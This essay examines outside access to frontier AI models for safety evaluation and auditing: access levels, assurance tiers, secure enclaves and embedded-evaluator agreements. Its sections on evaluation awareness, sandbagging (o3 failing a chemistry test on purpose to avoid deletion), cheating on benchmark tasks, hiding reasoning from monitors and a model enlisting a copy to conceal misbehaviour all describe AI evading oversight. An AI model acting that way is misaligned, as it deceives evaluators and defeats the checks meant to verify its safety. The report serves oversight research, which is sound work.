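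Recognising a test matters less if the model then behaves as it would have anyway, and a model can consider whether it is being tested far more often than this changes its choices. In one of AISI's tests before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings in its own behavioural audit and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company had not said how the choices changed or by how much. The omission is serious because readers cannot correct a safety score for a bias of unknown size and direction.

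A test can make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the description was right. This suggests that some models did badly because they had misunderstood what the testers wanted.

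peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems at first to contradict this. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, one added line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. But the line told the model that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, so it gave away part of the objective as well as the fact of the test. The experiment covered a single task and took only a couple of days, so it is weak evidence about Fable 5.2 in general.

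Developers and evaluators can also disagree about why test results improve. After the incident with Mythos 5, later models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test, either of which could produce a good score.

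### Failing on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a bigger problem for a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test. The materials included a note that the developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

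The experiment shows only that a model can do this when testers give it a reason. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) likewise found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had no evidence yet that models tried to do so spontaneously. That finding is now a year old and predates the models with the highest rates of evaluation awareness.

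A model that fails a test on purpose does something close to deliberate concealment, but its developer may be as misled as the evaluator. The developer would be deliberately concealing evidence if it had trained the model to underperform, or if it had discovered the behaviour and reported the low score without mentioning it.

### How readable the reasoning remains

Researchers caught o3 because they could read its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called readable reasoning a promising but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

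On 2 December 2026 AISI published measurements from its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They measured, for example, how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

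As models become able to work out more without writing, their chains of thought need to contain less, so a blank or brief one is poor evidence that a model did little thinking. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and had no figures on how often models keep content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

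Developers report similar declines. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

Models seem to become harder to monitor mostly through the ordinary work of making them more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their basic training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text produced by other models. OpenAI called its measures imperfect but expected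 models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. A developer that knowingly accepts this loss of monitorability to get a better model isn't doing so to hinder verification. But if it knows about the loss and still cites clean-looking reasoning as proof of safety, the innocent explanation is harder to accept.

A model's reasoning is still worth reading. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judged that current systems were relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, because recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. That argument is limited because it rests on incidents that people noticed. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

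Brandwein's analysts could check whether a trace represented acceleration by comparing it with the laws of motion. Someone reading a chain of thought has no similar equation for checking whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in its June 2026 evaluation, even though OpenAI had removed several of the usual obstacles. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought, a version without safeguards, a guide to setting up its software and answers to a questionnaire.

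METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The trouble was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests that it was not supposed to see. METR calculated the result under three ways of treating these runs:

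| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the middle one has an upper bound of more than five years of full-time work. None of the three ways of treating runs where the model cheated is clearly right. Counting such a run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out discards data on long tasks, where METR has the least. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, and METR lost all its data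 on several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Cheating is common among frontier models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's results for five models, each with 475 runs of cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs, and the others ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%, with the older GPT-5.4 highest. METR, however, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. The rate evidently depends on the test as well as the model, and METR suspects that the wording of the instructions also affects it.

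METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's own evidence. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the model did not reach even the lower "High" level, a stronger claim than METR's published conclusion.

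Judging by the evidence METR published, OpenAI's conduct does not fit deliberate concealment. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

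METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because worse tendencies would then probably be found too. This holds only if the worse tendencies are about as easy to detect. METR recognised this and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot distinguish such a model from one that is actually safer using a traditional pre-release test. METR said they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

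## Which access does each kind of claim require?

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. An evaluator has to run a model to find out whether it can write malware. Checking whether a company's staff follow its policy on using AI internally requires reading records and interviewing people, and running the model would add little.

In January 2026, two groups of researchers published ways of grading access. Charnock and colleagues graded what the evaluator receives, and a group led by Miles Brundage graded how confident an auditor can be and how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

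### Model, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They sort model access by depth into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its outputs. This access can include more than a customer gets, such as earlier checkpoints, the raw chain of thought and a version without refusal training. The evaluator may also be able to turn off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers, but cannot see the computation that produces an answer.

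Grey-box access lets an evaluator see part of that computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one it calculates a probability for every possible token. A grey-box evaluator can read those probabilities and can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses.

With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It can also read gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter the output. The developer can provide this access through an API and keep the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on its own servers.

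Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that the evaluator misses. Here is an invented example. A model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. A black-box evaluator asks for it 100 times:

chance of never seeing it = 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer, an evaluator who can only sample its outputs would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. A grey-box evaluator can instead feed the answer to the model, read the probability of each token and multiply them to get the 1 in 1,000 figure directly. This calculation covers only one exact wording, so if the model could express the same answer in other ways, the result is a lower limit.

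More access can also reduce false positives, where the evaluator overestimates a danger. With more time, the evaluator can rerun a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it, and with more information, it can check whether the deployed system has the same tools as the tested one.

Charnock and colleagues mean information about training data, deployment settings, and the developer's own tests and safeguards. A low virology score, for example, is easier to believe if the evaluator knows that the developer excluded virology from the training data.

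They combine the three kinds of access into levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Basic facts about training topics, settings and safeguards | At least 20 business days | Find obvious dangers |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Estimate the upper limit of an ability and stress-test safeguards |
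| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Look for behaviour that prompts alone would miss |

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly feasible for developers. They called AL3 experimental because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

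One kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, is very hard to find through prompts alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. And an evaluator with only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation.

### How far the auditor must trust the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the company as a whole. A developer has many models and systems, so an auditor can be right about the model it tested but wrong about the company. Some internal tools may have broader permissions than the public product, and an audit of only the best-known model would miss them.

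Their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how confident an auditor can be:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor examines | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly through black-box access, with some internal information | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems with grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it |
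| AAL-3 | Years | All models with white-box access, training data, any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this plus the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

The two lower levels can uncover mistakes but probably not fraud. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, so it has a good chance of noticing if the company reported only flattering results, but it would not notice a secret training run. The two governments in the missile treaties would have had little use for such an audit, since each assumed that the other might try to deceive it.

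AAL-4 is for that situation. Brundage and colleagues based it on the standards for verifying arms control agreements and call it "treaty-grade". They think it may one day be needed to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

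### Four claims

One successful run refutes the claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and black-box access may be enough for that. Supporting the claim is harder, because the evaluator has to rule out other explanations for a low score. Testing a version without refusal training and with the filters off rules out refusals as the cause. Knowing the developer's own tools and methods makes it less likely that the evaluator prompted the model badly.

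The remaining possibility is deliberate failure, which the raw chain of thought may reveal. But a model can fail on purpose without writing that down, so the evaluator should also be able to fine-tune it. If a little training on correct answers to similar questions makes the score jump, the model probably had the skill already, because it could not have learned it from so few examples. Longer training might teach the skill and produce a false positive. This claim therefore requires at least AL2, unless the model is so far from dangerous that even a large underestimate would not matter.

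To check that safeguards hold, the evaluator has to attack the system with its safeguards on and set up as customers will use it. It also needs to be able to turn the safeguards off, so it can tell whether they blocked an answer or the model couldn't produce one. An evaluator has only weeks to find weaknesses that attackers can look for indefinitely, so it helps to see how the filters respond to each prompt and to know which weaknesses the developer has already found. This is AL1 plus the filter responses from AL2.

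A favourable result doesn't stay valid for long. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change the risk by relaxing a filter or adding a tool, even if the model stays the same. An attacker who stole the weights could also run the model without the filters, so an evaluator who has tested only the public interface cannot vouch for the safeguards once the weights are stolen.

Evaluators may not be able to tell from a finished model whether its training rewarded deception. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a model might start to deceive its developers partway through training and later hide the deception so well that tests of the final version find nothing. Apollo proposes three kinds of check. In the first, evaluators test intermediate checkpoints and read their chains of thought, to catch the tendency to deceive while it is still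 visible.

But the claim is about what training rewarded, and a checkpoint that deceives in an evaluator's test may never have deceived in training. The second check is therefore to inspect the training tasks, the model's attempts at them and the reward for each attempt. If deceptive attempts earned high rewards, the claim is false.

The third check covers how the developer responds to the model's reasoning. If staff notice alarming reasoning, they might train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but the effect of doing it many times is hard to distinguish from that of training the model to hide its reasoning. An evaluator can discover this repeated training only from a record of what staff saw and what they changed.

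White-box access to the final model would not replace any of these records. Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and even AL3 does not include the rewards from training. An AAL-2 auditor receives samples of training logs, which could show that training rewarded deception. To support the claim that training never rewarded deception, the auditor needs records of the whole run, which requires AAL-3.

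The last claim, that internal use follows company policy, is about the conduct of staff and the AI systems they run. The evaluator needs the policy, a list of the models in internal use with their permissions, the monitoring records, any exceptions managers approved, and interviews with staff who can say whether people follow the policy in practice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers supplied non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the raw chain of thought. Access to the models helps answer a related question, whether the monitoring would catch misbehaviour. AAL-2 is enough to find breaches in the areas the auditor samples, but only AAL-3 offers much protection against undisclosed systems.

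| Claim | Minimum access | Nearest level | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | A version without safeguards, raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, the developer's test methods, at least 20 business days | AL2 | Whether more effort would have brought out the skill |
| The safeguards hold | The system as customers will use it, the option of turning safeguards off, filter responses, known weaknesses | AL1 with part of AL2 | Attacks nobody tried, and later changes to the system |
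| Training did not reward deception | Intermediate checkpoints, training tasks, attempts and rewards, a record of the developer's interventions | AAL-2 to refute, AAL-3 to support | Deception that neither the reward system nor the evaluator recognised |
| Internal use follows our policy | The policy, a list of internal models and permissions, monitoring records, exceptions, staff interviews | AAL-2 for sampled areas, AAL-3 for the whole company | Use that left no record |

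### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research thinks outside evaluators need white-box access when they test for deception. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), which Apollo wrote with Brundage's institute AVERI, argues that a model may be aware it is being evaluated without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume this awareness is always present and affects every black-box result.

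In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's reasoning. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the share of runs with covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. A newer method, which translates activations into text, detected signs of awareness 16% of the time in a case where the model never mentioned it.

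Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive activations, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access and versions with fewer safeguards by default wherever they can reasonably suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in some models, so that they would treat a test as real, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo argues that a developer with such a tool should let outside evaluators use it too. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to what the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they do not need it.

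The argument is good, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which is more than ordinary black-box access but much less than full white-box access. The figures from activations are a good reason to distrust a clean chain of thought, but they come from different methods, and nobody yet knows how often a model recognises a test. Apollo also tests models for developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

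Access to a model's activations matters most for checking the claim that the model lacks a dangerous skill, because a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests. It matters much less for checking whether staff follow a policy.

### What could go wrong

Developers worry about what an evaluator could steal, leak or break. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project.

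They rated permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, since an intruder could use it to remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental leaks. A rival with access to training data could learn enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model. Even ordinary prompting carries some risk, because someone could collect answers in bulk and train a copy on them. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends increase all of these risks.

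These risks do not increase steadily from black-box to white-box access. Fine-tuning counts as grey-box access, but it changes the model's internals, so it falls into the category that Hurel and colleagues consider most dangerous. Evaluators still need to fine-tune a model when they check it for a dangerous skill. The danger is smaller if they fine-tune an isolated copy on the developer's servers, because the version that customers use does not change. The altered copy could still be harmful if someone stole it.

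The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them only indicative. Few of their real cases involve outside evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the complete model ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak shows the risk of handing over the weights, but it is a weak argument against access that keeps them on the developer's servers.

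The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, is more cautious than Apollo. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it favours "fit-for-purpose" assessments. An outsider might check the developer's own tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, and should receive "only the minimum information necessary" for the job. Someone reviewing the design of a biology test, for example, needs the questions and scoring rules but may not need the model. If a model is far from any danger threshold, a limited check of the developer's work may be enough.

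The Frontier Model Forum fits access to the purpose, which is reasonable and much like the table of claims above, but it lets the developer decide when to bring in outsiders and how much they can examine. A developer could commission a review of its test design and never let anyone check whether it ran the tests properly. The Forum acknowledges that a design review cannot reveal this. The Forum also lists training data among the things to protect, but evaluators cannot check the claim about deception without some access to that data. Apollo's rule of equal access deals with this better, because the developer has to justify a refusal. Under SALT II, by contrast, the side missing the data had to show why the loss mattered.

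### Which arrangement answers which worry

Theft of the weights is the easiest worry to address, because an API can return activations or accept fine-tuning data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. But the developer runs those servers, so it can see the evaluator's prompts and could swap in a different model.

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents not even the machine's owner can read, can deal with both problems. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and the hardware produces a cryptographic proof of what ran. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI and then by Singapore's AI safety institute. Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or the responses. An evaluator using an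 enclave can therefore ask its questions without revealing them, which the United States could not do in the SALT II dispute.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that also publishes the proof, so that users can check whether the model they are using passed the audit. The proof identifies the tested model. To show that customers get the same model, the developer needs a matching proof from the servers that customers use.

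Enclaves are less ready for white-box work. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company sells enclave services, report a test in which evaluators read the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. The enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary use, mostly because the tools for reading activations force the processor to send the graphics chips one instruction at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic. A slowdown of a third would be tolerable for most evaluations, and the bigger gap is in software. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the hardware as ready for production, but the layer that would give evaluators activations without exposing the weights as still needing to be built and tested.

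Hiding an evaluator's prompts from the developer also prevents the developer from checking them for misuse. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries to catch anyone who is copying the model or using an unsafeguarded version for an attack. The conflict is manageable when the evaluator has a fixed set of questions, but harder to manage when the evaluator wants to explore freely.

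For training records, Apollo Research distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk and secrets that fit into a few sentences. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so the evaluator can study it on the developer's machines while the developer limits how much data can leave. The evaluator could also send the developer instructions for an AI system that scans the training data for deception, and receive the scores and the most suspicious examples, but would then have to trust the developer to scan everything. To start with, a developer could share an old training run, or only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

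Secrets of the second kind include a model's design and the details of its training method. An evaluator who learns one of these will still know it after leaving, so the developer has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where a small team sees the sensitive material and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The same approach suits the decision records and interviews that an auditor needs in order to check internal use.

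## What access have developers granted, and on what terms?

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with this. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everything the model does. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo therefore wants developers to take on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside a company's offices or systems with an employee's access.

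In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo thinks testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. By mid-November both companies had agreements with evaluators, but the terms differed greatly.

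### The agreements

METR ran the first large exercise before either promise. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had to approve disclosures of their non-public information. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

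In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information instead and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and has company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish without a veto from Anthropic, though the company can require narrow redactions.

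OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, named on 16 November in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

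The first table compares what the evaluators can see. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research has its own row because most of the study took place before the October announcement.

| Arrangement | Staff and duration | Systems and records | Contact with employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | One month, February to March | Most capable internal models, raw chain of thought, information on internal use and monitoring | Unclear |
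| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks, August to October | Data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use | About 15 interviews |
| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, ongoing | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team | Works in Anthropic's offices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems | Approved contacts; others only after telling OpenAI |
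| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety documents | Works on site; OpenAI approves the staff |

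The second covers publication and money.

| Arrangement | What the developer can remove or block | Payment | Who gets the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four developers | Companies approve disclosures of non-public information | None | METR also wrote private reports |
| METR's acceleration study | Any non-public information | None, but free tokens | Anthropic has refused to give them to a parliamentary committee |
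| METR at Anthropic | Narrow redactions, no veto | None | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and employee statements that OpenAI has not attested | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Confidential information | Unclear | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI | Confidential information | None | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

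OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

The arrangements differ in labour as well as access. METR's acceleration study took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly six person-months. Apollo's pilot could take up to 24 person-months if all six people work on it full-time.

### Talking to employees

An evaluator can use documents to answer the questions they think to ask, but employees can also mention things the evaluator had not thought of, such as a monitor that often fails or a test result that worried the team. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx thought only two of OpenAI's four assessors were really allowed to talk to employees.

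Apollo has a list of employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If someone not on the list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who wants to report a problem quietly, because OpenAI would learn of the approach and probably who made it.

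Apollo says it cannot use information from discussions with approved OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this, or it can look for a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines and the records are unclear, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can tell the public that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

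There is a reasonable case for the attestation rule. The engineer may be wrong or know only part of what happened, and a formal statement commits the company to something that others can later check. Vance's private talk with Gromyko in 1978 showed that an informal exchange is weak evidence. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over facts that nobody wrote down. It would be more balanced if OpenAI had to give a reason for refusing to make a statement, and if Apollo could at least publish the subject of the refused statement.

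### What evaluators can publish

A redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. Its effect depends on what the developer can remove. Transluce agreed that OpenAI could ask for redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". This category is broad, because the purpose of embedding an evaluator is to let them see non-public information.

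Apollo's agreement also limits the reasons for redaction. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, for the same reason as SALT's ban on deliberate concealment. Most unfavourable evidence from inside an AI company is also confidential, so the company can nearly always give a commercial reason for removing it.

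Transluce also accepted a restriction that applies regardless of how sensitive a particular fact is. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. If they found that OpenAI's tests worked well on the released models but missed serious deception in the internal one, the public report would include only the first finding. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it. Outsiders would get genuine results, but only about models OpenAI had chosen to release, much as each side under New START chose which of its launches to share data on.

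Evaluators have, however, won the right to discuss these limits. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

American analysts could at least see that a telemetry channel was encrypted, but readers of an ordinary evaluation report cannot tell whether the developer refused a request or cut a paragraph. If the evaluator is free to disclose refusals and promises to do so, a report that mentions none is evidence that there were none. This right is limited, because Transluce can report a refusal by OpenAI only if it knew enough to make the request.

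Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators operate. A common format makes evaluations easier to compare and would fill many of the cells marked "unclear" in the tables above. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, but Transluce intends to apply AEF-1 to one. A report could follow the standard closely and still leave out every result on internal-only models, because recording a restriction under AEF-1 does not lift it.

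Disagreements with OpenAI go first to the assessor's contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This gives it a second hearing, which neither side had in the Standing Consultative Commission, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own parent organisation.

### A review that rejected the argument

Before the embedded agreements, METR had reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about its own risks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but thought the report did not adequately support it.

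Much of the problem lay in a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. The sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough. On one question, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR thought the argument also overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

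METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, because a company that had automated some of its research might well keep quiet about it.

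METR received non-public material for the review. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists material that METR retained from an earlier review: a version of a risk report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But a reader could understand the main faults METR described, such as counting a missing answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which reflected the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

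### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence removed

In November METR published a conclusion that outsiders could not examine in the same way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes what METR found when it tried to measure how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the increase was due to AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

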